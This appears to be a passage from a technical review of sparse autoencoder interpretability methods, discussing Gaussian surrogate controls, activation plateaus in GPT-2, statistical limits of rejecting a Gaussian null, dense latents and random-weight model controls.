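Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared the SAEs on two SAEBench metrics: sparse probing, using a classifier on a single latent, and SCR, which measures how well removing latents eliminates a spurious correlation.

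| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |

Whitening lowered explained variance by about four percentage points but raised sparse probing accuracy by more than five, so the SAEs that reconstructed better were worse at isolating labelled properties. That the two measures can move in opposite directions is unsurprising, since the covariance already accounts for much of the explained variance. The drop in SCR for TopK was not statistically significant.

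The results do not show directly that higher-order structure caused the improvement, because whitening also changes how easily the SAE trains and how strongly the penalty affects each direction.

The result also depends on whether the reconstruction error is measured in the original or the whitened coordinates. Sarawatula and Klindt write that they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the method gives equal importance to all directions. For latents along the principal components, measuring the error in the original coordinates keeps the preference for high-variance directions, and applying the sparsity penalty in whitened coordinates strengthens it. If $v$ is a direction's variance, the activation threshold in standard deviations is then proportional to $1/v$, rather than $1/\sqrt{v}$ as it is without whitening.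 All directions have the same threshold only if the error is also measured in whitened coordinates.

#### Whitening both datasets

None of the experiments above combines whitening with surrogates, but the two would work well together. An analyst could whiten both the real activations and their Gaussian surrogate, train the same SAE on each, and measure the error in whitened coordinates. Neither dataset would then have high-variance directions that the SAE could fit to lower its error, so any reliable difference between the results must come from the structure that the surrogate lacks.

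The control would also take little compute, because a whitened Gaussian surrogate is standard normal noise whatever model the activations came from. A single set of SAEs trained on 768-dimensional noise could therefore serve as the baseline for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and both of Li's vision encoders, provided the training settings and the number of tokens were the same.

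## Does the model itself respond to the structure that a surrogate removes?

An SAE can represent real activations more sparsely than Gaussian ones, but the model might not use the extra structure. One way to test this is to put a surrogate activation into the model, run the remaining layers and see whether they respond as they would to a real one.

### The functional test

Take a real activation $x$, called the base, and another vector $y$, called the target. Move the base a distance $\alpha$ towards the target,

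$$x(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\frac{y-x}{\lVert y-x\rVert},$$

and run the rest of the model from there. The response is either the L2 (straight-line) distance that the last layer's activations move, or the KL divergence between the old and new next-token predictions, which is zero if the two agree. The surrogate comparison uses real activations from unrelated text as targets in some runs and Gaussian surrogates in others.

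If the surrogates have the right mean and covariance, real and surrogate targets have the same mean squared distance from the base, because that distance depends only on those statistics. For a short move $\delta$, the KL divergence and the squared L2 distance are both close to a quadratic form $\delta^{\mathsf T}A\delta$, where $A$ depends on the base. Its average over many moves is $\mathrm{tr}(A\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}])$, which contains only second-order statistics. The average response to short moves therefore cannot distinguish real targets from Gaussian ones, apart from the effect of rescaling every move to the same length. Distinguishing them requires longer moves or a statistic other than this average.

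Researchers expected a difference because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each active feature adds a little noise to the others, and Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with these features has to suppress that noise. If so, a change to the activations that is spread over thousands of features should have little effect, while a change of the same size along only a few features should have a larger one.

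### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested this on GPT-2 small. They ran ten-token texts through the model and changed the last token's activation just before the second of 12 layers. Moving the activation in isotropic directions, which ignore the covariance, had much less effect than moving it towards covariance-matched Gaussian vectors, so the researchers used the Gaussian vectors as their random baseline.

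In one experiment, rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the model's predictions until about 40°, but the predictions began to change immediately when the rotation started from a Gaussian surrogate. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is called an activation plateau.

In another experiment they always started from a real activation and varied the target. The model's predictions changed sooner when the activation moved toward another real activation than toward a Gaussian one, so they called the directions toward real activations "sensitive directions". The difference disappeared when they changed the activation at the twelfth layer instead of the second, which suggests that the layers in between cause it.

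KL divergence can exaggerate plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues found that it gives a step-like curve even for changes made at the very end of the model, where no layers remain to correct anything. With L2 distance, the early part of the curve slopes gently instead of being flat.

A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that superposition isn't needed to explain the results, because similar texts have similar activations and usually need similar predictions. Any accurate model should therefore be stable around real activations, but it needn't be stable elsewhere. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't show whether superposition is present, but replied that some mechanism must still produce the stability. Whatever the explanation, the model responds differently around real activations than around Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance.

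### Synthetic activations built from SAE latents

Giglemiani and colleagues measured the effect of the target more precisely, in the same model and at the same layer. They moved each base toward a target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the L2 distance after the last layer rose fastest. Over 1,000 moves of each kind, that step averaged 41 for real targets and 52 for Gaussian targets with matched mean and covariance. The standard deviation was about 10 steps for both, so the distributions overlap, but the difference between the averages is about 25 times its standard error.

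They also built synthetic targets to test whether an activation is just a "bag of SAE latents". They encoded the base with a public SAE, noted how strongly each latent was active, and assigned those strengths to other latents. They chose the new latents in several ways:

- at random;
- matched by sparsity, with each replacement drawn from the ten latents whose sparsity was closest to the original's;
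- structured, which also copies each latent's cosine similarity to the strongest one, and gives the new strongest latent a cosine of about 0.42 with the old one, the average between two real activations;
- structured, but without the 0.42 constraint.

A more distant target can delay the response, so they repeated the experiment with steps equal to 1% of the distance to the target. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for each row and for the real targets. It is 0 if they are identical.

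| Target | Fastest change, fixed steps | KS | Fastest change, % of the way | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Sparsity-matched | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |
| Structured, no 0.42 constraint | 50.2 | 0.31 | 54.5 | 0.17 |

With fixed steps, the structured targets look almost real, and most of this advantage comes from their distance. Combining the two sets of averages puts real and Gaussian targets at a distance of roughly 40, structured ones at 39, sparsity-matched ones at 44 and the other two at 46. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that relationships between latents matter, but the 0.42 constraint mainly puts the target at the right distance.

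Giglemiani and colleagues recognise the effect of distance, but write that matching sparsity still helps with relative steps. This is inconsistent with their table, where randomly chosen latents come closer to real targets than sparsity-matched or structured ones do. Still, all four kinds of synthetic target cause the change 54% to 57% of the way along, much closer to the 52% for real targets than to the 65% for Gaussian ones.

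By contrast, the difference between real and Gaussian targets is as large with relative steps as with fixed ones. The two kinds of target have the same mean and covariance, up to estimation error, so GPT-2's later layers must be sensitive to some higher-order structure.

Synthetic activations did worse as starting points. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of activation towards a Gaussian target and recorded when the L2 distance passed 20. Real activations had the flattest plateaus, structured and Gaussian ones were similar, and sparsity-matched ones were the steepest. So a combination of latents that works fairly well as a target can still lack the stability of a real activation.

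### A problem with the directions

Moving an activation $x$ towards any target $y$ also removes $x$, because the direction $y - x$ contains $-x$. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that this made the earlier comparisons unfair. They instead used the direction $y_1 - y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are activations unrelated to $x$ and are either both real or both Gaussian.

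They applied these moves before the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, at every position in about two million tokens, and averaged the KL divergence. Directions that contained $-x$ had larger effects. Among directions without this term, real and Gaussian ones hardly differed. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

I don't think this overturns the difference between real and Gaussian targets. Both kinds of direction contained $-x$ in the earlier experiments, so subtracting $x$ cannot by itself favour real targets. But a move towards $y$ eventually reaches a real activation, whereas a move from $x$ along $y_1 - y_2$ generally does not. The old test measures how the model responds as it approaches a real point, while the new one measures only its response to directions.

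The new test is also less sensitive to higher-order structure. Subtracting one independent activation from another halves the excess kurtosis along every direction and cancels any skewness, so the real directions are closer to Gaussian. And for short moves, the average KL divergence depends almost entirely on the covariance, as shown above.

The layer and the measure also matter. In a longer write-up of the same experiments, Lee reports that for changes at layer 2, removing $-x$ makes a minimal difference to the L2 distance at the last layer. This setup is close to Giglemiani and colleagues', so their result may well hold after the correction, but testing this would require rerunning their measurement with the new directions.

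#### SAE directions against the better baseline

The covariance-matched baseline also changed what earlier work seemed to show about SAEs. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than an isotropic random change of the same size, and called this pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the result, but found that the effects of covariance-matched changes were generally much closer to those of the SAE's errors, although this varied between layers.

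They then moved activations along the decoder directions of single latents that were not active in the text. These moves always had more effect than isotropic ones. How they compared with covariance-matched moves depended on the type of SAE and on how many latents it uses per token. Sparser SAEs had more influential latents. Lee notes that these latents could be more aligned with the top principal components, in which case the covariance would explain their influence.

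End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than only its activations. Surprisingly, their latents were not more influential. In a comparison at similar sparsity, the latents of the basic end-to-end version had the least effect.

### Larger models and mixtures of directions

These 2024 experiments all used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, but plateaus also occur in other models. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) reports that Janiak and colleagues found sharper plateau boundaries in larger models and with more training.

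*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a model responds more readily to a candidate feature direction than to a mixture of two such directions. It covers six models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It doesn't replicate the comparison above, because it didn't use Gaussian target activations.

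They rotated activations at layer 2 without changing their length, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they found the angle at which the median response over 30 texts crossed a threshold. Let this angle be $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the two pure directions, and $\alpha$ for a mixture with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

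$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If the response depends only on a quadratic form in which the two directions are separate terms, $p$ is 2, and the model responds no more strongly to pure directions than to mixtures once each direction is scaled by the model's sensitivity to it. If $p$ is above 2, mixtures need a larger push to produce the same response. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

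| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The contrastive result held in all six models, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested SAE latents only in Gemma, using the 33 most active latents in a single SAE.

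The random differences are the closest thing here to a Gaussian surrogate. Each is the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations, so it has the same covariance as the activations, up to scale. Averaging over 60 independent activations also divides the excess kurtosis along any direction by 60. The random differences are therefore close to draws from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations, and they behave like isotropic directions. Principal components also give $p$ near 2, so high variance alone doesn't explain the larger exponents.

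The effect is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives $\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2-1/p}\sin\alpha_1$ for an even mixture. With $p = 2.42$, the mixture needs a push about 6% larger than a pure direction does, and with $p = 2.28$ about 4% larger. If each direction had an independent threshold, the mixture would need a push 41% larger.

The effect may be larger than measured if the directions only approximate the true features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features, but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give little weight to the exact values because the toy network is very different from a language model.

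### Which directions matter?

The difference between real and Gaussian targets concerns whole activations, so it doesn't identify any direction that the model uses. Sparse features could produce it, but so could simpler structure. After one layer of GPT-2, an activation probably still depends mostly on the current token. A real target would then represent another token, while a Gaussian target might not resemble the activation for any token. Drawing each surrogate from a Gaussian fitted to a single token's activations would test this explanation.

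The synthetic targets are more closely tied to an SAE because they consist of its decoder directions. But Giglemiani and colleagues did not build targets from another sparse dictionary, such as ICA components or the latents of an SAE trained on Gaussian surrogates. If those worked equally well, sparse combinations in general would explain the result, rather than the specific directions that the SAE learned from real activations.

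The exponent does test directions, and the SAE latents in Gemma have higher exponents than the covariance-matched directions, but this doesn't establish that the latents are the model's own features. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so they regard $p > 2$ as necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. They also note that the model might push activations back towards a curved surface on which real activations lie. Its stability would then not depend on a fixed set of feature directions.

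## Why does rejecting a Gaussian null not show that features are meaningful?

SAEs need far fewer active latents for real activations than for Gaussian surrogates, and GPT-2 responds differently to the two. It is tempting to conclude that the latents are meaningful, in the sense that the model has learned to represent something and the latent's label describes it. Written out, the argument has four steps:

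1. If the activations were independent draws from a Gaussian, a result this extreme would be rare.
2. The result is this extreme.
3. So the activations are probably not independent draws from a Gaussian.
4. So the latents are meaningful.

A surrogate test can establish step 3. Step 4 also requires that only meaningful features can make activations non-Gaussian, which is false. A given mean and covariance determine exactly one Gaussian, so rejecting it rules out only that distribution.

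Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that the features are meaningful, a 50% chance that the activations are non-Gaussian for a more mundane reason, and a 10% chance that the activations are Gaussian. If the test always rejects non-Gaussian data and wrongly rejects Gaussian data 5% of the time, a rejection raises the probability of meaningful features only to 44%, and the probability of the mundane explanation rises to 55%.

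Even the 10% is generous, because the exact distribution of activations is discrete and so can't be Gaussian. An activation is a function of the text up to that token, and there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Schreiber and Schmitz describe a similar problem with signals. They found the plain Gaussian null of limited interest because very few of the series that people consider for nonlinear analysis pass even a simple test for Gaussianity.

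Chaos researchers often made the same leap from step 3 to step 4. Chaos implies nonlinearity, but many argued as if nonlinearity also implied chaos. Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of a recording from inside the skull during an epileptic seizure. A nonlinear predictor had a smaller error on the recording than on any of 99 surrogates, so the test rejected the null at the 1% level. But the error was still more than half the signal's standard deviation, which made chaos unlikely, and the test did not show what kind of nonlinearity was present.

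### Vectors of varying length

The simplest dull alternative is a Gaussian whose scale changes from token to token. Let $x = s\,g$, where $g$ is Gaussian with mean zero and $s$ is a positive random number independent of $g$. Along any direction $w$, the projection is $w \cdot x = s\,(w \cdot g)$. If $w \cdot g$ has variance $v$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x)^2] = v\,\mathbb{E}[s^2], \qquad \mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x)^4] = 3v^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^4].$$

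The excess kurtosis is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[s^4]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2} - 3 = 3\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s^2)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2} = 3\,\mathrm{CV}^2,$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation of $s^2$, its standard deviation divided by its mean. The variance $v$ has cancelled, so every direction has the same excess kurtosis.

Whitening turns $g$ into a standard normal vector, up to a constant, and leaves $s$ unchanged. The whitened distribution is therefore the same in every direction. As with Gaussian data, ICA has no basis for selecting one rotation over another, yet all the components it returns will have heavy tails.

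Very little variation in $s$ is needed to produce a detectable effect. If $s$ is 0.9 on half the tokens and 1.1 on the other half, the excess kurtosis is 0.12, which is 24 standard errors in a sample of a million independent tokens. Scale mixtures of this kind can also have much heavier tails. *Variational Elliptical Processes* (2023) shows that they include Student's t distribution, which with five degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of 6 in every direction, close to the 7 of the sparse source in the first section.

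*The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (Javed, 2026) derives the fourth-order structure of a more general case, in which the random scale also shifts the mean along a fixed direction. Setting this shift to zero gives the formula above. If longer vectors tend to point in that direction, its kurtosis differs from that of the others, and it can be the highest when $g$ has equal variance in all directions. A single number per token that controls its scale could therefore give ICA a component to find.

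Whether varying length affects a surrogate test depends on the discriminating statistic. A test based on kurtosis will reject the Gaussian null because of varying length alone. In a TopK SAE without biases, however, doubling an input doubles its reconstruction, so the squared error and the squared length both grow with $s^2$, and the fraction of variance unexplained is the same for $x$ as for $g$. TopK SAEs usually have biases, so the match would only be approximate in practice, but varying length alone is a poor explanation for a large gap in their reconstruction error. An elliptical surrogate, which keeps every whitened length, would show whether varying length explains the gap.

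### Other non-Gaussian data without learned concepts

Variation in length affects all directions equally, so it should not make latents stable across seeds, but other sources of non-Gaussian structure affect some directions more than others. The examples in the table assume that everything else about the data is Gaussian.

| Source | Example | Excess kurtosis | One direction stands out? |
|---|---|---|---|
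| Varying length | Scale 10% above or below average | 0.12 everywhere | No |
| Mixed documents | Variance of 1.8 in half the tokens and 0.2 in the rest, along one direction | 1.9 | Yes |
| Position | Steady drift along the text, with 30% of the variance | −0.11 | Yes |
| Token frequency | A word that makes up 0.1% of the text, with a random vector | 190 | Yes |
| ReLU | A neuron active on 5% of Gaussian inputs | 80 | Yes |
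| Extreme token | One token in a million, 12 standard deviations out | 0.02 | Yes |

In the token-frequency example, every word in a vocabulary has a vector of 768 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and each token of a text takes its word's vector. One word's tokens have a value of about 27.7 along the direction of that word's vector, while other tokens are typically within one or two units of zero. If the word makes up one token in a thousand, it adds 0.77 to the variance and 590 to the average fourth power. The excess kurtosis is then about $593/1.77^2 - 3$, or roughly 190.

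Liu and Han's GPT-2 component for the word "after" had a kurtosis of 298, which is in the same range. A latent along a random word vector could also earn a high auto-interpretability score, because it detects one word accurately. This structure comes from the uneven frequencies of words and requires no training, which is also why models with random weights are a useful control.

Rectification is at least as serious a problem. If a layer's neurons receive independent Gaussian inputs, their ReLU outputs are independent non-Gaussian sources, which ICA is designed to recover. With enough data, ICA would return the individual neurons, and the same ones in every run. They would be non-Gaussian and reproducible, and the next layer would use them, whether their weights were trained or random.

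An amplitude-adjusted surrogate could reproduce these ReLU outputs, but not the result of multiplying them by the next weight matrix. Schreiber and Schmitz demonstrate the problem with the exponential of a linear Gaussian process, which satisfies the amplitude-adjusted null. When they subtracted from each value the value five steps earlier, the test rejected the null for the differences at the 1% level. Taking differences is linear, but it mixes values that have already passed through a nonlinear function, as a weight matrix does with the outputs of many neurons.

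A single extreme event can be enough to reject the null. Schreiber and Schmitz gave a linear process one large kick, which produced a spike. Their surrogates kept the spectrum and the values but turned the spike into many short ones, and the test again rejected the null at the 1% level. They argue that an outside event caused the spike, so it is not evidence that the process is nonlinear. Massive activations are more regular than such a spike, but a handful of them can determine the result of a kurtosis test in the same way.

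### Learned structure with the wrong label

Even if a latent responds to something the model has learned, its label may be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Earlier work had interpreted such latents as reasoning features.

One study tested the 100 latents with the largest difference in activation for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The first test inserted a few of the tokens that activated each latent most strongly, for instance three single words, into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became active. For each of the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the latent and paraphrased reasoning so that the latent stayed inactive. No latent passed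 all the tests.

Their definition of a reasoning feature is strict, since it requires the latent to stay active under any paraphrase that keeps the reasoning. A latent that detects the word "wait" fails this definition but could still be a real feature. It fires rarely and selectively, as do the latents that separate real activations from Gaussian ones, so a surrogate test would have counted it as a success whether it was labelled a reasoning feature or a word detector.

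### Drift in time series

Time-series researchers have measured how often an uninteresting departure from the null leads to a rejection. The usual cause is drift in the data, which standard surrogates lack. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls this problem the nonstationarity trap.

In *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, Timmer simulated a linear Gaussian oscillator with an average period of 10 steps and let its amplitude rise and fall by 30% every 250 steps. This variation is hardly visible in a plot and leaves the spectrum practically unchanged. With 8,192 points and 50 surrogates, the test clearly rejected the null at the 5% level. It also rejected the null when the amplitude stayed constant and the period varied by 15%.

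Timmer's first signal has the form $s\,g$, where the scale $s$ varies smoothly over time. By the formula above, its excess kurtosis is 0.5. He used amplitude-adjusted surrogates, which keep the kurtosis, but the test still rejected the null. Those surrogates contain the same large values as the data but don't group them into the same stretches of time. In a text, long activation vectors may cluster in some documents or positions, so matching their overall distribution would not be enough for a statistic that depends on token order.

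Schmitz and Schreiber, in *Surrogate data for non-stationary signals*, point out that a single test reveals little about the false-positive rate, so they ran 1,000 tests for each process. Each test used nine surrogates and had a nominal false-positive rate of 10%. For an oscillator with a drifting period, they cut the series into segments, made a surrogate of each and joined the surrogates together. Segments about half as long as the drift cycle brought the false-positive rate down to 10%, except when the drift was strong and needed shorter segments.

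Drift can also make a test reject the null too rarely, so an unsuitable null can hide structure as well as produce false signs of it. In another of their examples, the correlation between successive values rose gradually from the start of the series to the end. The test rejected the null in only 2.3% of cases, when it should have done so in 10%. The surrogates had a constant correlation, which made them easier to predict than the data, but the test was designed to detect data that were easier to predict than the surrogates.

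Schmitz and Schreiber restrict their remedy to slow changes, excluding jumps and spikes. Fitting separate Gaussians to different documents or positions would similarly fail to account for a few massive activations within a group.

### Sample size and effect size

A kurtosis test on activations also becomes too sensitive as the sample grows, because the standard error from the section on ICA, $\sqrt{24/n}$, shrinks. With enough samples, even a direction with an excess kurtosis of 0.02 is statistically significant.

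| Independent tokens | Standard error | 0.02 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 4.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0015 | 13 |

An excess kurtosis of 0.02 would go unnoticed at ten thousand tokens, but at a million the test rejects the Gaussian null almost every time, even though the distribution is the same. With that kurtosis, about 0.283% of values typically lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, instead of 0.270%. It is hard to see how an interpretability method could benefit from such a small difference. A variation of about 4% in the scale of the vectors would be enough to cause it.

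No real activations are exactly Gaussian, so a statistic that can detect the kind of departure present will always reject the null given a large enough sample. The p-value then mostly reflects how many tokens the analyst collected. The size of the difference, measured in units that matter for the claim, is more informative.

In an example from neuroscience, Mediano and colleagues compared magnetic brain recordings of 131 people at rest and during a simple task, using a measure of how hard each signal is to compress. Their method attributed about 7.5 of the roughly 8 units of difference between the two conditions to the spectra. The parts due to the phases and to their interaction with the spectra were in the opposite direction. With so many participants, every part was still significantly different from zero at most sensors, so a significance test alone would not have shown that the spectra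 contributed much more than the phases.

Li's comparison of vision SAEs shows why the choice of units also matters. For SigLIP, unexplained variance rises by a tenth of its original value, while the number of active latents rises by nearly a factor of four. Both increases would be highly significant in a large enough experiment.

Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the surrogates does not give an effect size. For an average over tokens, such as kurtosis, that standard deviation shrinks as the sample grows, so the ratio, like the p-value, depends on sample size. Ma and colleagues used Cohen's $d$, which divides a difference in means by the spread across individual texts. That spread does not shrink with more texts. They called a latent token-driven only if $d$ was at least 0.8 and the p-value was below 0.01.

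Javed notes that two distributions may have similar overall kurtosis but very different tails in particular directions. Mardia's kurtosis, a common overall measure, averages the fourth power of each activation's length after whitening, then subtracts the Gaussian value. It depends only on these lengths, so an elliptical surrogate would reproduce it. To argue for particular features, an analyst should report how much kurtosis differs between directions, measured on tokens that were not used to choose those directions.

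### Meaningful directions that are Gaussian

Conversely, a direction can be meaningful even if it looks Gaussian. Suppose the activations are exactly Gaussian, and the model classifies a sentence as positive if $w \cdot x$ is above zero and as negative otherwise. A linear classifier trained on labelled sentences would find $w$ and predict the model's classifications perfectly. But the excess kurtosis along $w$ is zero, and after whitening the activations have the same distribution along every direction, so ICA cannot find $w$ from unlabelled activations at any sample size.

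A Gaussian surrogate would preserve this feature. The surrogate and real vectors have the same distribution of projections onto $w$, and a later layer that uses the sign of the projection would work as before. Failing to reject the null would therefore be correct, but it would not show whether the model uses $w$.

A real model could plausibly have meaningful directions with Gaussian activations, because a quantity that adds up many small, independent pieces of evidence, such as the overall tone of a long paragraph, tends towards a Gaussian distribution. The covariance is also partly a product of training, so a surrogate that keeps it may keep meaningful structure too.

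Sparse methods may even discard meaningful structure of this kind. Ma and colleagues analyse a toy model in which an activation is $a v_1 + b g$. The direction $v_1$ stands for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a Gaussian vector of average squared length one, spread over $m$ other directions. It stands for the many ways in which a piece of reasoning can vary. They assume a perfect dictionary with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of activations, and show that the recovered part of $b g$ has an average squared length of at most

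$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2b$, the bound is 48% of the original for 100 directions, 5% for 400 and less than 0.01% for 1,600. A cue of strength $a = b$ would keep 81% of its squared length regardless of the number of directions. Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, since real reasoning need not be Gaussian and the model ignores how SAEs learn. Still, the calculation shows how a sparsity penalty can preserve the cue while removing the rest.

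### Dense latents

Dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are the best evidence that a latent can be meaningful without being sparse. Many researchers suspected they were training artefacts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied them mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

They found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. An SAE would probably also use such a pair to represent a Gaussian coordinate.

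Sun and colleagues tested whether training causes dense latents by removing the subspace those latents span from the layer 25 activations and training a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore depend on something in the activations, but it could be the covariance. A Gaussian surrogate with enough variance in the same directions might also produce dense pairs, and these might vanish when those directions are removed. The few largest principal components do not fully explain the dense latents, since only one pair lay mostly along the first component and the other dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five.

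The evidence for meaning comes from what the latents do:

- **Position.** Some track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.
- **Confidence.** One latent strongly affects how spread out the model's next-token predictions are. The effect largely disappears if one freezes the scaling in the final normalisation, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence.
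- **Spelling.** In the last layer, some promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. They make up a fifth of the dense latents there.
- **Current topic.** Some pairs switch between the main subjects of a text, such as healthcare and a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested the topic pairs by pushing the model's activations towards one latent or the other. They then used a language model to classify which latent's examples the generated text resembled. The share of unclear cases was 2% to 5% when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The effect of these directions on the output seems to depend on the context, so no fixed label would describe them.

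All this supports the claim that a frequently active latent can have a function. It doesn't quite show that a Gaussian direction can have one, because Sun and colleagues measured how often latents are active rather than the shape of their distributions. A latent that tracks position in a text, for example, is unlikely to be exactly Gaussian. Sun and colleagues also explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features.

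Still, a search for heavy tails would rank many of these directions last. A feature that is either on or off has negative excess kurtosis if it is on for between 21% and 79% of tokens. Keeping only the least Gaussian components would probably discard the position and confidence signals along with the noise.

### What a matching score rules out

Schreiber and Schmitz write that "there is no such thing in statistics as testing a result against surrogates"; one can only test a null hypothesis. This is a fair warning about rejections, but a surrogate can be very useful when the scores on the real and surrogate data agree.

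Suppose a researcher reports that an SAE explains 90% of the variance, and offers this as evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. The Gaussian surrogate contains no sparse features. If the same SAE also explains 90% of the surrogate's variance, destroying the higher-order structure made no difference to the score, so the score is not evidence for sparse features. This argument doesn't depend on what "meaningful" means, needs no labels, and applies to any score that can be computed on both datasets.

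The claim requires the scores to be equal within a margin too small to matter. A non-significant difference between a few noisy runs would not establish this. The researcher should instead decide beforehand how large a gap would still support the claim, then estimate the difference with a confidence interval.

The argument also applies only to the score. Li's SAEs explained nearly the same share of the variance in real and Gaussian SigLIP tokens, but the latents' effects did not match. A claim about the latents therefore needs its own statistic, compared with the surrogate.

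## What do controls other than surrogate activations add?

A surrogate replaces a model's activations and keeps the rest of the study unchanged. Researchers can instead randomize the model's weights, parts of the SAE, the inputs or the choice of latent. Each of these controls tests a different explanation for a good result, and researchers have tried them on real models more often than they have tried covariance-matched surrogates.

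### Random weights

The random-weight control keeps the text and the architecture but replaces the trained weights with random numbers. The analyst then trains a new SAE on the resulting activations. Whatever that SAE finds must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE itself.

Bricken and colleagues ran this control in 2023 by comparing a trained one-layer language model with a random one. Many latents from the random model responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to arbitrary-looking subsets of contexts such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. Auto-interpretability scores clearly separated the random model from the trained one.

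Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back;
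- the model as it was before training;
- a negative control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word has a different vector each time it occurs.

For 100 latents sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of the latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activate that latent. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the negative control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower, which fits the earlier result from a one-layer model. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for trained and randomized versions.

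#### Word detectors

One critic replied on a forum that the scores are similar because single-token latents are easy to describe accurately. The critic pointed out that all three latents shown for the random model were single-token latents, and that trained models also have latents that track position in the text, which one would not expect in a random model.

Three examples are weak evidence, but Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the reply. For each latent, they took the examples that activated it most strongly and calculated the share $q_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares,

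$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t,$$

is zero if the latent is active on only one token, and about 2.1 if its activation is spread evenly over eight.

| Version | Auto-interpretability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises through the layers |
| Randomized weights | Close to trained in larger models | Usually lower, without the same rise |
| Fresh random embeddings | Near chance | High throughout |

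Entropy alone can't identify abstract latents, because the negative control also has high entropy. Only the trained models had both good explanations and latents that became less specific to single tokens in later layers.

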